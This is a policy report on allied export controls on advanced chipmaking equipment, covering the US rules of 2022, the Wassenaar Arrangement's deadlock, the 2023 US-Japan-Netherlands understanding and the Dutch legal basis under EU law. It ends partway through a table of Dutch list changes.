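# Allied Export Controls on Advanced Chipmaking Technology: The US-Japan-Netherlands Arrangement and the Legal Power of Other Allies to Join

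## Chipmaking tools, export controls and the limits of the multilateral regimes

An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item, technology or service abroad without a government licence. States apply such rules to weapons and to dual-use items, which are goods, software and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Advanced computer chips and the machines that make them are dual-use items, and the United States has restricted China's access to both since October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the machines that American companies do not, adopted their own controls in 2023. They acted outside the multilateral regimes, four standing groups of states that agree by consensus what to control. Such parallel measures are called plurilateral controls. Other allies also hold parts of the supply chain, and whether they join depends on what their laws allow as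 well as what their governments want.

### Why chips matter, and who makes the tools

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together, so access to them limits who can build the strongest systems. American officials treat that computing power as a security matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's controls on dual-use items, cited security again in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule meant to stop foreign actors from using US-based computing technology to threaten national security. European governments also see military value in AI. In July 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, listed its military benefits as faster and more precise operations, quicker sorting of surveillance and satellite data, and better prediction of when equipment needs repair, but warned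 that the same speed could cause unintended escalation.

Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, explained to a Senate committee in February 2023 why a government would require a license to sell a machine that etches silicon. According to his *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, a modern military needs advanced computers to design its equipment, the computers need advanced chips, the chips need production tools, and the tools need components of their own. The US rules of October 2022 extend down this chain to the components, while traditional export controls stopped several stages closer to the weapon.

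Factories build chips in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Other machines then etch away the unwanted material, clean the surface and inspect the result. American firms are strongest in deposition, etching and inspection, and Japanese firms in coating and cleaning. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates lithography. It is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the newest generation, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a legal survey from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

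Factories can still make advanced chips with the previous generation of technology, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. They do this through multi-patterning, which means exposing the same layer several times to print finer features than a single exposure allows. According to the 2026 Just Security policy essay *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, Chinese firms have done this with older immersion machines that they stockpiled before the Dutch controls covered them. A control on EUV alone therefore leaves a good deal of advanced production possible.

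CSIS counts Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, along with Japan and the Netherlands, among the countries that hold chokepoints in the chip supply chain. German firms supply the mirrors and lasers inside ASML's EUV machines. South Korea makes some chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's leading-edge processors. CSIS also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that a typical chip's inputs may cross borders 70 times or more.

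American controls would probably achieve much less without Dutch and Japanese participation. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Those figures are a judgement that nobody can test, but it is hard to dispute that such help would shorten the time, since Dutch and Japanese engineers already work on closely related problems.

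### Four kinds of control

A licence requirement obliges an exporter to apply for permission, which officials may grant or refuse. According to the secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, they may weigh the destination, the situation in the region, the sensitivity of the item, the buyer's credentials and the stated use. A government can make the requirement close to a ban by adopting a presumption of denial, under which it refuses applications unless the exporter shows a reason to grant them. The United States generally does this for sales of controlled chips to China. Two countries can therefore require a licence for the same machine and still treat the same order differently.

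The simplest type is the list-based control, which requires a licence to export items that fit a given description. In October 2022 BIS added four entries to the US control list, covering high-performance chips and related tools and software. Anyone exporting a listed machine to a covered destination needs a licence, whoever the buyer is.

An end-use control applies to an item because of what it will be used for, even if the item appears on no control list. In 2022, BIS began requiring a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items that would be used to make advanced-node chips in China, so even an ordinary pump can need a licence if it is going to a production line for those chips. BIS first defined them as logic chips of 16 nanometres or below, DRAM memory of 18 nanometres or below, and NAND storage with 128 layers or more, and it has revised the definition since.

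An end-user control imposes a license requirement based on who the recipient is. The main example is the US Entity List, which includes the Chinese electronics company Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura. These controls are prone to evasion through intermediaries. CSIS notes that for years the United States blocked chip sales to customers with open ties to the Chinese military but let commercial buyers purchase the same chips, and the blocked customers got them through shell companies.

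Finally, a services control restricts help such as maintenance, training or advice, whether or not a controlled item crosses a border. For example, an American engineer needs a US licence to service a foreign-made machine in an advanced Chinese chip factory.

Allied governments do not have all four types of control. Wolf told the Senate in 2023 that most allies generally lacked the legal authority to impose controls outside the regimes, and noted that the Europeans had fitted their export restrictions on Russia into sanctions law. CSIS, writing after the Dutch and Japanese measures, was more favourable about list controls, finding that the allies it surveyed can generally add items to a national control list beyond those the regimes have agreed. Their powers are more limited for the other three types. The EU and its members have no end-user controls and must use sanctions to reach a named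 company. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower end-user controls than the United States. Allied end-use controls cover weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, with a possible exception for the EU, and allied services controls cover only weapons of mass destruction.

This gap is partly due to interpretation. American services controls were also tied to weapons of mass destruction until 2022, when BIS decided that helping to make advanced-node chips in China "could involve 'support'" for such weapons. Allied governments have not interpreted their own rules that way. New statutes would give them the power to control chip services, but reinterpreting existing ones might too, where the wording is broad enough.

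### How Wassenaar adds an item

Most states base their control lists on those of the four regimes. Members make political commitments without a treaty, and each implements what the group agrees through its own law. The figures below, from Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*, are participant numbers at the end of 2023.

| Regime | Year | Subject | Participants | Russia a member? |
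|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear materials and technology | 48 | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons | 43 | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use items | 42 | Yes |

Wassenaar is the regime that matters most for chips. SIA (2022), the American chip industry's association, told BIS that Wassenaar's dual-use list contains most of the semiconductor items that the regimes control. The list has more than 1,000 entries, and its electronics category has a section for production and test equipment. Dutch trade journalists at Bits&Chips (2023) traced the blocking of EUV shipments to China, about three years earlier, to a Wassenaar entry that described lithography equipment with EUV's capabilities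 without naming EUV.

*Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) describes the calendar for adding an entry. A member state drafts a proposal in thirteen sections, covering the new wording, the technical justification and whether states outside the group already sell the item. It uploads the text in early March so that other governments can decide their positions. In June the Experts Group meets for two weeks, sorts the year's proposals (around 60 in an average year), sets up technical working groups for the difficult ones and polls each state. Negotiation continues over the summer. If the experts reach conditional agreement in the autumn, the text goes to the Plenary, the annual meeting of all members, which is normally held in December. Each member must then change its national rules, which can take anywhere from no time to almost a year.

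A proposal that succeeds at the first attempt needs nine months to pass and perhaps another year to take effect in every member country. Each failed round adds twelve months, and by an unwritten rule the sponsor must withdraw and rewrite a proposal that has not passed within three years. CSIS estimates that the whole process takes up to three years even in favourable conditions. Delay was already a problem in the 1990s, when a new threshold for computers took around two years to go from proposal to national law. Computer performance was likely to double in that time, so delegates had to guess where to set the threshold.

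The consensus rule is the harder obstacle. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), requires consensus for every decision, so any one of the 42 members can block a change. Even before the war in Ukraine, several states had blocked all list changes in a given year to make a larger political point. But Russia, a founding member, now has a standing reason to refuse what Western governments want.

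Even if Russia cooperated, Wassenaar would be poorly suited to a China policy. Under the same text, Wassenaar "will not be directed against any state or group of states" and should not impede genuine civil trade. Under the drafting guidelines, members should also define items by measurable characteristics and avoid controls that depend on end use, so an entry can describe a lithography machine by its resolution but cannot single out machines bound for advanced factories in China. Each member decides for itself whether to license the export of a listed item, even if another member has refused a licence, but it must notify the group if it approves an essentially identical sale within three years of that refusal.

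### The Cold War predecessor

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), by contrast, had a declared target, the Soviet bloc. Its 17 members, the United States and its allies, reviewed the control lists together and coordinated their licensing policies. COCOM based its definition of a controlled computer on the perceived state of Soviet computing. Wassenaar's criteria cover an item's military importance and who else sells it, without reference to a particular adversary.

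COCOM was informal and nominally voluntary, but the US Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act, threatened to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that let controlled technology go to the Soviet bloc. After the Cold War, the 17 members opened talks on a successor in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Brockmann and Héau describe the resulting Wassenaar Arrangement as a deliberate move away from using export controls against a chosen group of adversaries. It had a wider membership than COCOM but dropped the target group and the joint approach to licensing.

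### The deadlock since 2022

In December 2022, allied members' significant proposals failed to win consensus. Wolf and Weinstein, in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*, treat this as clear evidence of the damage Russia's membership does. That year's changes did, however, include new controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor.

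The pattern has continued since then. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Russia vetoed several additions and that other updates were incremental. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes for lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of some temperature sensors, but does not mention chipmaking tools. The members next meet in December 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth year.

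Two other regimes are in a worse state. The Missile Technology Control Regime held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group again failed to agree on a public statement. American interest in the regimes has also weakened. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, as Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI noted in June 2026.

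Members have changed how they work around the veto. Proposals on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing reached technical discussion in Vienna, and governments then adopted the blocked items in their national controls. In September 2025 the European Commission added a set of these national entries to the EU's common control list. The Vienna meetings are thus still useful because they supply shared technical wording, which lets companies and customs officers in different countries work from the same description. This route suits items that most members already want to control, but it does not get an unwilling state to adopt the controls.

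### Proposals for a club of suppliers

Wassenaar's control list is a minimum, so members may control additional items. Specialists disagree about whether to organise these additional controls collectively. One proposal, "Wassenaar minus one", would have like-minded members continue without Russia. WorldECR (2024) reported that US and EU officials discussed versions of it in January 2024, including excluding Russia outright. Exclusion would seem to require Russia's own agreement, since every decision under the founding text needs consensus.

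Wolf and Emily Weinstein, then a research fellow at Georgetown University, want a fifth regime alongside the existing four. It would take up the traditional controls that Russia blocks and cover matters outside those regimes' mandates, such as the use of commercial technology in human rights abuses and China's policy of drawing on civilian industry for military ends. Because a regime could take years to build, they propose starting with common standards for national law. Each ally would give its export control agency the power to act quickly against unlisted items, end uses, named companies and particular countries. Wolf's draft standards also include a promise not to use controls for protectionism.

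They list the objections they hear from officials: export control staffs are already overstretched, no government has a clear vision of what the regime would cover, China might retaliate against members, and allies dislike naming countries as targets. They answer that legislatures should pay for more experts and that the allies should write a vision together, since a fairly small group of them makes almost all the technologies in question. They consider reforming Wassenaar instead hopeless while Russia holds a veto. The objection about incentives seems harder to answer, because joining brings a country's exporters more restrictions, while staying out lets them sell what American competitors cannot. Wolf replies that unilateral controls eventually fail, which is a good reason for Washington to want partners but gives a partner much less reason to volunteer.

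The Just Security essay proposes a "CoCom 2.0" to fill that gap. It would have six members (the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan) and would begin with chipmaking tools before moving to the rest of the supply chain. Countries that align their controls would get better trade terms, and the Battle Act serves as precedent for putting pressure on those that do not. The STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, would direct the State Department to coordinate such controls with allies. A practical advantage of the new group is that it would include Taiwan, which is essential to any chip policy but is not a member of Wassenaar.

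Bromley and Maletta see a danger in this direction. The regimes' controls apply to all destinations and rest on shared non-proliferation aims, and widespread use of controls against chosen states could discredit export controls in general, including those on nuclear and chemical technology. Many states outside Wassenaar also copy its lists, and fewer would probably adopt a rival list from six rich exporters. György Molnár, who heads Wassenaar's secretariat, called its lists "a public good" in August 2026. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026) counted 45 partner countries with which Wassenaar holds regular discussions.

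The coverage argument is fairly weak for chipmaking tools. A control on EUV machines needs only one government to act, and most other advanced tools come from a handful of countries. The argument is stronger for controls on parts, chemicals and resale, because more countries can supply those items or pass them on. The legitimacy argument is stronger, although neutrality has not earned the regimes much goodwill in Beijing. China already regards Wassenaar as hostile and humiliating, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), and several developing states have joined its criticism of the regimes at the United Nations. The regimes risk losing the goodwill of countries that adopt their lists voluntarily.

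So far no fifth regime exists, and Bromley and Maletta observe that proposals for one have won little support. Governments have preferred to deal with one technology at a time. When Wolf testified in February 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan were close to such a deal on chipmaking tools. He thought this was probably the first time since the Cold War that allies had controlled specific items against a particular country outside the regimes, except in response to an invasion.

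## The January 2023 understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands

The deal on chipmaking tools that Wolf described to the Senate came less than four months after BIS issued its 7 October 2022 rules. None of the three governments has published the terms. Outsiders know them only from anonymous officials, a few cautious company statements, and the rules that the Netherlands and Japan announced afterwards.

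### The US rules of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages over two weeks, starting with the controls on chipmaking equipment. A new entry on the US control list, 3B090, covers 11 types of equipment useful only for advanced chips. BIS will normally deny a license to export this equipment to a factory in China if a Chinese company owns the factory. It decides case by case if the owner has its headquarters in the United States or in a country on one of two lists of trusted partners.

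Most of the machines in an advanced chip factory are also used in older ones, so a list of specialised tools does not cover them. The end-use rule does, because it applies to anything under US jurisdiction that the exporter knows is meant for an advanced-node plant in China. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, whose 14-nanometre plants face a presumption of denial for all US equipment, while its 28-nanometre plants may still buy general-purpose machines. Exporters who do not know what a Chinese chip plant makes still need a licence to send it production equipment, materials, software or technology from the control list's electronics category. The end-use rule also covers items for making chipmaking tools in China, so that American parts do not end up in Chinese substitutes for American machines.

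BIS then restricted what "US persons", meaning American citizens and companies, may do with foreign-made goods that US export law does not otherwise cover. Without a licence, they may not ship such goods to an advanced chip factory in China, arrange the shipment, or service them there.

This restriction needed an unusual legal argument. Congress had let BIS control the activities of US persons only in certain areas, mainly weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. BIS reasoned that advanced chips supply the computing power for modelling nuclear explosions and simulating missiles. The existing controls generally applied only to people who knew that they were contributing to a weapon, and China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made that hard to know. BIS therefore used its power to "inform" the public that an activity could support such weapons, which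 makes a licence compulsory even when nobody can tell where the chips will go. CSIS calls this a "novel judgment". The use of supercomputers in nuclear weapons work is well established, and the US government says openly that it uses its own machines this way. The argument is weaker when it extends from some advanced chips to every factory that makes them, because many of those chips go into phones and other consumer products.

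The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to certain foreign-made items produced with US technology, software or equipment. BIS extended it to advanced chips, supercomputers and 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. The legal note *United States Announces Export Controls* explains that this cut off indirect access to American technology through foreign manufacturers. But Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still sell China many of their own machines.

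### Why Washington moved first

CSIS gives two reasons for the US decision to act alone. Chinese companies were buying tools as fast as they could in expectation of new controls, so each month of negotiation would have given them time to buy more. The administration also wanted to show allies that it would not ask them to accept losses it was unwilling to accept itself. BIS also cited urgency when it issued the tool controls without first seeking public comment.

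The danger was that foreign companies would take over the sales that American firms had given up. In the types of equipment that American firms dominate, Dutch and Japanese firms had found direct competition unattractive, because they would have spent billions on research to win a small, unprofitable share of the market. With the Americans shut out of China, a challenger could recover its costs there and then compete with them everywhere else. The United States would have lost revenue and gained stronger competitors, while China's chip industry carried on. CSIS quotes a US official who told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

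There were early signs that the danger was real. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, told a House committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies had at first suggested the rule would help their business in China, according to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*. Remarks made so soon after the rule came out are weak evidence that the companies planned whole new product lines, but they suggest the companies did not expect their own governments to follow quickly.

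Accounts differ on how far Washington consulted the Japanese and Dutch governments before imposing its October 2022 controls. CSIS writes that Washington designed the controls after consulting key allies, while *Towards a Chip-Alliance?*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports complaints that it had not. Dutch documents suggest that Washington talked to The Hague without securing its agreement. In answers to parliament in 2022, the Dutch government confirmed regular talks with the United States about exports of chip technology, including the effects of American policy on Dutch companies. But its letter to the lower house on 1 December described the October measures as unilateral.

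### From quiet talks to a reported deal

The United States began pressing the Dutch over EUV machines in 2018, and Dutch officials subsequently stopped renewing ASML's export licences for them, according to Caixin Global's *US-led chip talks targeting China closer to deal, ASML says* (2023). In 2022 the pressure spread to older equipment. After a Bloomberg report that July, Dutch MPs asked whether Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, had requested a ban on DUV machine exports at a meeting on 1 June.

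How much choice the Dutch had is disputed. *US-Dutch 'deal' on export controls reeks of coercion* (Van Gerven, 2023) draws on Politico's reporting to argue that they had little. In this account, Washington first tried to work through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for transatlantic economic policy. When that failed, it negotiated with the threat of further unilateral measures in the background. The threat was credible because the foreign direct product rule gave Washington a basis for claiming control over more Dutch machines. But the Dutch government also stated aims of its own, including keeping Dutch goods out of foreign weapons and preserving the country's technological lead. Pressure probably affected the timing and scope of the Dutch decision more than its general direction, though people outside the talks cannot tell by how much.

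Reports of an agreement to limit exports of chip technology to China first appeared in December 2022. After the newspaper *Financieel Dagblad* reported an accord on 12 December, two MPs asked the Dutch government whether this was true. The ministers replied that they could not discuss confidential talks with partner countries and that no change of policy was at hand (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma*, 2022). Civil servants had briefed MPs behind closed doors on 8 December.

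In January President Biden met separately with the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers, Fumio Kishida and Mark Rutte, to press for tighter controls. Rutte told reporters that the subject was so sensitive that his government communicated about it "in a very limited way" (Durbin and Madhani, 2023, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*). Officials from both countries then travelled to Washington for talks led by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. The talks ended on 27 January, and Bloomberg reported a deal that would extend some of the October controls to companies including ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron (cited in Reuters, 2023, *US secures deal with Netherlands, Japan on China chip export limit*).

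Officials have confirmed very little on the record. Asked that Friday whether the talks had covered a chip agreement, Biden said yes, "but a lot of it is private". John Kirby, the White House's national security spokesman, declined to say whether there was a deal. The clearest acknowledgement of one came on 31 January from Graves, who said "We can't talk about the deal right now" and suggested asking the Dutch and the Japanese, as reported in *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China* (Alper and Shepardson, 2023). Other officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the parties still had details to settle. All three governments declined to comment on the content, according to the National Law Review. Two years later, CSIS was still writing of a "reported deal".

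The Dutch and Japanese announcements that followed in March 2023 mentioned neither China nor any agreement with the United States. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said his government had no particular country in mind. Asked directly about the omission, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, answered that Dutch export control policy is country-neutral (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Eppink*, 2023). The Dutch government traces that neutrality to the EU's dual-use export regulation. A signed text aimed at China would therefore have been legally awkward for the Dutch as well as diplomatically damaging.

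### Working out the terms from outside

The companies knew little more about the agreement than the public did. ASML (2023) announced on 28 January that it understood governments had made progress towards an agreement on advanced chipmaking technology, "including but not limited to advanced lithography tools". The next day it told the Associated Press that it did not know the details. Kitco's *Curbs imposed by the Dutch government under pressure* (2023) reports that ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, was still describing what the company "understood" in the annual report two weeks later. These statements are useful because ASML had strong reasons not to mislead its investors, but they are based on what others had told the company.

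Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of CSIS tried to reconstruct the terms from what the United States needed. It wanted Japan and the Netherlands to block exports to China of their advanced lithography machines, which American firms do not make, and to stop their companies from selling China substitutes for the American tools it could no longer buy. People with knowledge of the deal confirmed both points to Allen and Benson.

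That left the question of which lithography machines counted as advanced. The Wassenaar list covers machines with a light source shorter than 193 nanometres. EUV machines meet that test, but immersion DUV machines and the older "dry" DUV machines both use light of exactly 193 nanometres. Wassenaar's alternative test, based on the smallest feature a machine can print, does not count the gains from multi-patterning and gives the same result. The Dutch were already blocking EUV exports, so a new deal had to cover less advanced machines. Allen and Benson concluded that it probably covered immersion DUV machines but not dry ones. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, had recommended the same cutoff in 2021 to limit Chinese production at 16 nanometres and below, the threshold also used in the October rule. A Chinese company, SMEE, was already marketing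 dry DUV machines, though poor ones, so a ban on foreign dry machines would have had less effect.

Later events mostly confirmed this reconstruction. In March, ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) said that the company would need licences for its most advanced immersion DUV systems, a somewhat narrower group than immersion technology as a whole. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, the Japanese list of 23 types of equipment includes lithography, deposition, etching and cleaning, which is consistent with a promise not to replace American tools. The reconstruction was less accurate about the law. It pointed to a clause in the EU regulation about weapons of mass destruction, and suggested that Washington had stressed the nuclear link partly to remind the Dutch that they could use that clause. The Dutch regulation instead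 relied on a clause about public security.

The match on equipment is good evidence that the understanding covered advanced lithography and at least some other tools. It cannot establish the full terms, because later rules show only what each government did, not what it had promised. If a government quietly dropped a pledge, or carried it out through unpublished licensing policy, the rules would not show it. Allen and Benson warned that the Dutch might never announce a switch to a presumption of denial. Their method also assumes that Washington got most of what it wanted, which could make the deal look more complete than it was. They called their suggestion that the deal restricted consulting services "more speculative", and Wolf's testimony to the Senate suggests that it did not.

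### The gaps that Wolf identified

Wolf (2023), in *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls*, welcomed the deal as a significant achievement but told senators on 28 February that it apparently left out much of the October rule. He hedged because he had not seen the terms either. He named three gaps:

- **Support by citizens.** The deal would not restrict what Dutch or Japanese citizens do to help advanced chip production in China. They could repair a foreign-made machine in such a factory without the licence that an American engineer would need, as long as the job involved no controlled parts or technology.
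- **End-user controls.** Neither ally would adopt anything like the Entity List. The United States had put SMEE on that list in December 2022, which CSIS thinks helped to win over the Dutch and the Japanese, whose companies SMEE hopes to rival. Yet their own suppliers could still sell it unlisted parts that US rules did not cover.
- **Toolmaking in China.** The deal would include no controls specific to the production of chipmaking tools there, or to supercomputers. A ban on selling a finished machine does not by itself stop the sale of ordinary components to a Chinese company that is trying to build a similar one.

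Willems raised a related problem with the deal, which he warned might prove a "Pyrrhic victory". If the allies did not copy the broad US end-use rule for advanced factories, their companies could sell general-purpose machines to a plant like SMIC's 14-nanometre line while American companies could not.

Willems and Wolf were partners at the same law firm, Akin Gump, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected experts. But later evidence supports them. When Japan's controls took effect in July 2023, Wolf said US rules still restricted "other items and services the others do not" (quoted in Akin's *Reuters Quotes Kevin Wolf on Allies' Tensions Around US Chip Restrictions*, 2023). In March 2025, CSIS found that no ally had publicly imposed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies in the way the United States had.

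Foreign maintenance helps Chinese factories now by keeping the advanced machines they already own in production. The toolmaking gap probably matters more in the long run, because a China that can build its own tools would no longer need anyone's licence. Wolf's main complaint was that Dutch and Japanese firms could keep selling China items and services that their American competitors could not. This gave the American firms a reason to lobby for either stricter allied rules or looser American ones.

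### What an unwritten arrangement gains and loses

Because the deal was informal, the three governments reached it much faster than the Wassenaar Arrangement can change its control list. Each could rely on powers it already had, so none needed its legislature to approve an agreement, which was convenient for a Dutch coalition with a thin majority. The controls took longer, with the Netherlands issuing its regulation in June 2023 and Japan's taking effect in July, so Chinese buyers had time to buy equipment before the controls applied.

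Secrecy also let the allies deny that they were acting against China on American instructions. China has often used trade restrictions to punish other governments, and CSIS believes that the parties kept quiet to make retaliation less likely. Schreinemacher's letter of 8 March, in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), accordingly presents the Dutch controls as national measures. China still treated them as part of a three-country arrangement, and at a World Trade Organization meeting in April its officials called for closer monitoring of the arrangement and urged its members to notify the organisation formally. China's ambassador to the Netherlands told a Dutch newspaper that his country "won't just swallow this".

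Deniability can help even when nobody believes the denial, because a government that has not been publicly named as a target can respond mildly without losing face. In the spring of 2023 China opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American memory chip maker, while the Dutch and the Japanese had so far received mostly complaints and threats. This difference fits that explanation, but China also had an obvious reason to target the United States, which had led the campaign.

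This drawback is clearest in licensing. Japan does not apply the American presumption of denial, according to Akin, and the Dutch assess each application on its merits. A&O Shearman's *The Netherlands joins the US in restricting semiconductor exports to China* nevertheless expected the Dutch to refuse licences for the targeted products, so Dutch and American decisions may differ less than the two policies do, though outsiders have no good way to check. Wolf (2024), in *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the US-China Playing Field*, recalls that the members of COCOM coordinated even individual licensing decisions. The 2023 arrangement has no known equivalent, and if an exporter loses a sale because its government refused a licence that a competitor abroad received, it has no shared standard to appeal to.

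There is also no public procedure for settling disagreements. The governments may have agreed on one privately, but Dutch ministers have not claimed any leverage over Japan. In March 2023 an MP asked Schreinemacher what guarantee she had that Japan would carry out the agreed measures. She answered that Japan decides its own policy, as the Netherlands does (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van lid Boutkan*, 2023). The MP also asked whether she would withdraw the Dutch controls if Japan adopted only controls that hardly affected its own companies. She said no, because the cabinet had weighed the Dutch interests for itself.

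## The Netherlands

The European Union controls trade policy, so the Dutch government needs authority under EU law to require licenses for exports of a new type of machine. A public security clause already gave it that authority in 2023, and Dutch ministers have relied on the clause for every extension of the chip controls since. They can use it quickly and without other governments' consent. But it covers only exports from the EU, which excludes some of what Dutch companies do for customers in China.

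### From EU law to a ministerial order

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) sets the EU's dual-use rules. Its Annex I lists the items that need a licence to leave the EU from any member state. The list mostly follows controls agreed in the multilateral regimes, so in early 2023 it covered EUV machines but not immersion DUV machines.

Article 9 lets a member state ban the export of items missing from that list, or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's official summary. The Dutch version of this power is Article 4 of the Strategic Goods Decree, which lets the foreign trade minister create a national control list by ministerial regulation, an order the minister signs without a vote in parliament.

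Liesje Schreinemacher, the minister at the time, used this power in June 2023. Her order, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. It has seven short articles and an annex describing the advanced chipmaking equipment it covers. Article 2 forbids anyone to export this equipment from the Netherlands without a licence. Her successors have extended the controls by replacing the annex.

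The Dutch process is much faster than the Wassenaar process. Schreinemacher signed the order on 23 June, the gazette published it on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. The next extension, in 2024, took effect the day after publication.

"Export" in the order means leaving the EU's customs territory. Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023) explains that shipments to other member states need no licence. A Dutch machine could therefore go freely to a factory in Germany, and a later sale from there to China would be a German export. Koutrakos's *The Reform of Common Rules on Exports of Dual-Use Goods* (2000) gives such detours as a reason why the member states needed common rules. Steptoe's *Revised EU dual use regulation to enter into force* notes that Article 10 of the regulation partly remedies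 this by letting other members enforce the Dutch listing. However, a Dutch parliamentary paper published by Officiële bekendmakingen expressed doubt that they would adopt the listing quickly, since so few countries have this equipment.

### How far "public security" stretches

The best guidance on the meaning of "public security" comes from two judgments that the European Court of Justice gave on 17 October 1995. In both, the court interpreted a 1969 regulation that made exports free in principle but let member states restrict them on grounds including public security. Article 9 uses the same term, so the court's reasoning probably applies there too.

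*Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (European Court of Justice, 1995) arose from Germany's refusal to license the export of a vacuum-induction oven to Libya. Werner, a German company, had installed a repair shop with a foundry there between 1979 and 1982, and applied to send the oven in 1991. The government refused because it feared that such equipment would help Libya's missile programme. The German court that heard Werner's challenge suspected that the government was protecting the country's reputation more than its security, and asked the European Court of Justice whether EU law allowed this.

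The Court first held that a restriction on exports is trade policy even when its purpose is foreign policy or security, and that a member state may adopt one only with specific authorisation from what was then the European Community. It then interpreted that authorisation broadly. Public security includes external security, and "a serious disturbance to foreign relations" may affect it. The Court added that governments can no longer treat a state's security in isolation, because it depends on the security of other countries.

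The companion case, the European Court of Justice's *Leifer* judgment (1995), arose from the criminal prosecution of three men accused of supplying equipment and chemical products to Iraq between 1984 and 1988 without the required licences. The Court held that, because the security clause is an exception to free export, courts must not extend it further than the protected interest requires and should ask whether a milder measure would work. Governments still have discretion to decide what their security needs. Where there is a threat, they may make the applicant prove that the goods are for civilian use. They may also refuse a licence simply because the goods are suitable for military use, depending on circumstances such as the political situation in the destination country.

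The Dutch order fits this case law fairly well. Its explanatory note argues that the listed tools make chips that can contribute to advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and that uncontrolled exports therefore have "implications for public security interests, including international peace and stability" (translation by Mayer Brown, 2023). The note also calls the measure proportionate, citing the country's unusual position in the chip supply chain. A licence requirement is milder than a ban, which helps the order meet the test in *Leifer*.

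Other parts of the justification are weaker. The 2023 note mentions further significant consequences for the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies, but does not describe them. The note two versions later, in the Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), drops the reference to weapons of mass destruction and refers to undesirable "(military)" end use. The Dutch trade magazine Computable lists avoiding dependence on China and keeping the country's technological lead as further Dutch motives. A court that followed *Leifer* would probably not accept an economic lead by itself as a public security interest, and the order does not rely on one.

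*Werner* is also relevant to the Dutch claim that export controls must be country-neutral. The German list entries in that case applied only if the buyer or destination was in Libya, and the Court did not object. The case concerned the 1969 regulation rather than current law, and nobody had asked the Court directly about controls that name a country. Still, the judgment suggests that EU law leaves more room to name a country than the Dutch government uses, and that the government's country-neutral approach is at least partly a choice.

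### What the Dutch list has covered since 2019

The first Dutch restriction did not require a national list, because ASML already needed a licence to send EUV machines to China, and the government withheld it from 2019. Immersion machines did not need a licence, so the government had to write the 2023 order before it could restrict their export.

Ministers have changed the list three times since then.

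| In force | Change | Licence applications the government expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | First list: the most precise immersion DUV scanners, three kinds of deposition tool, and EUV pellicles with the equipment to make them | 24 at first, then 20 a year |
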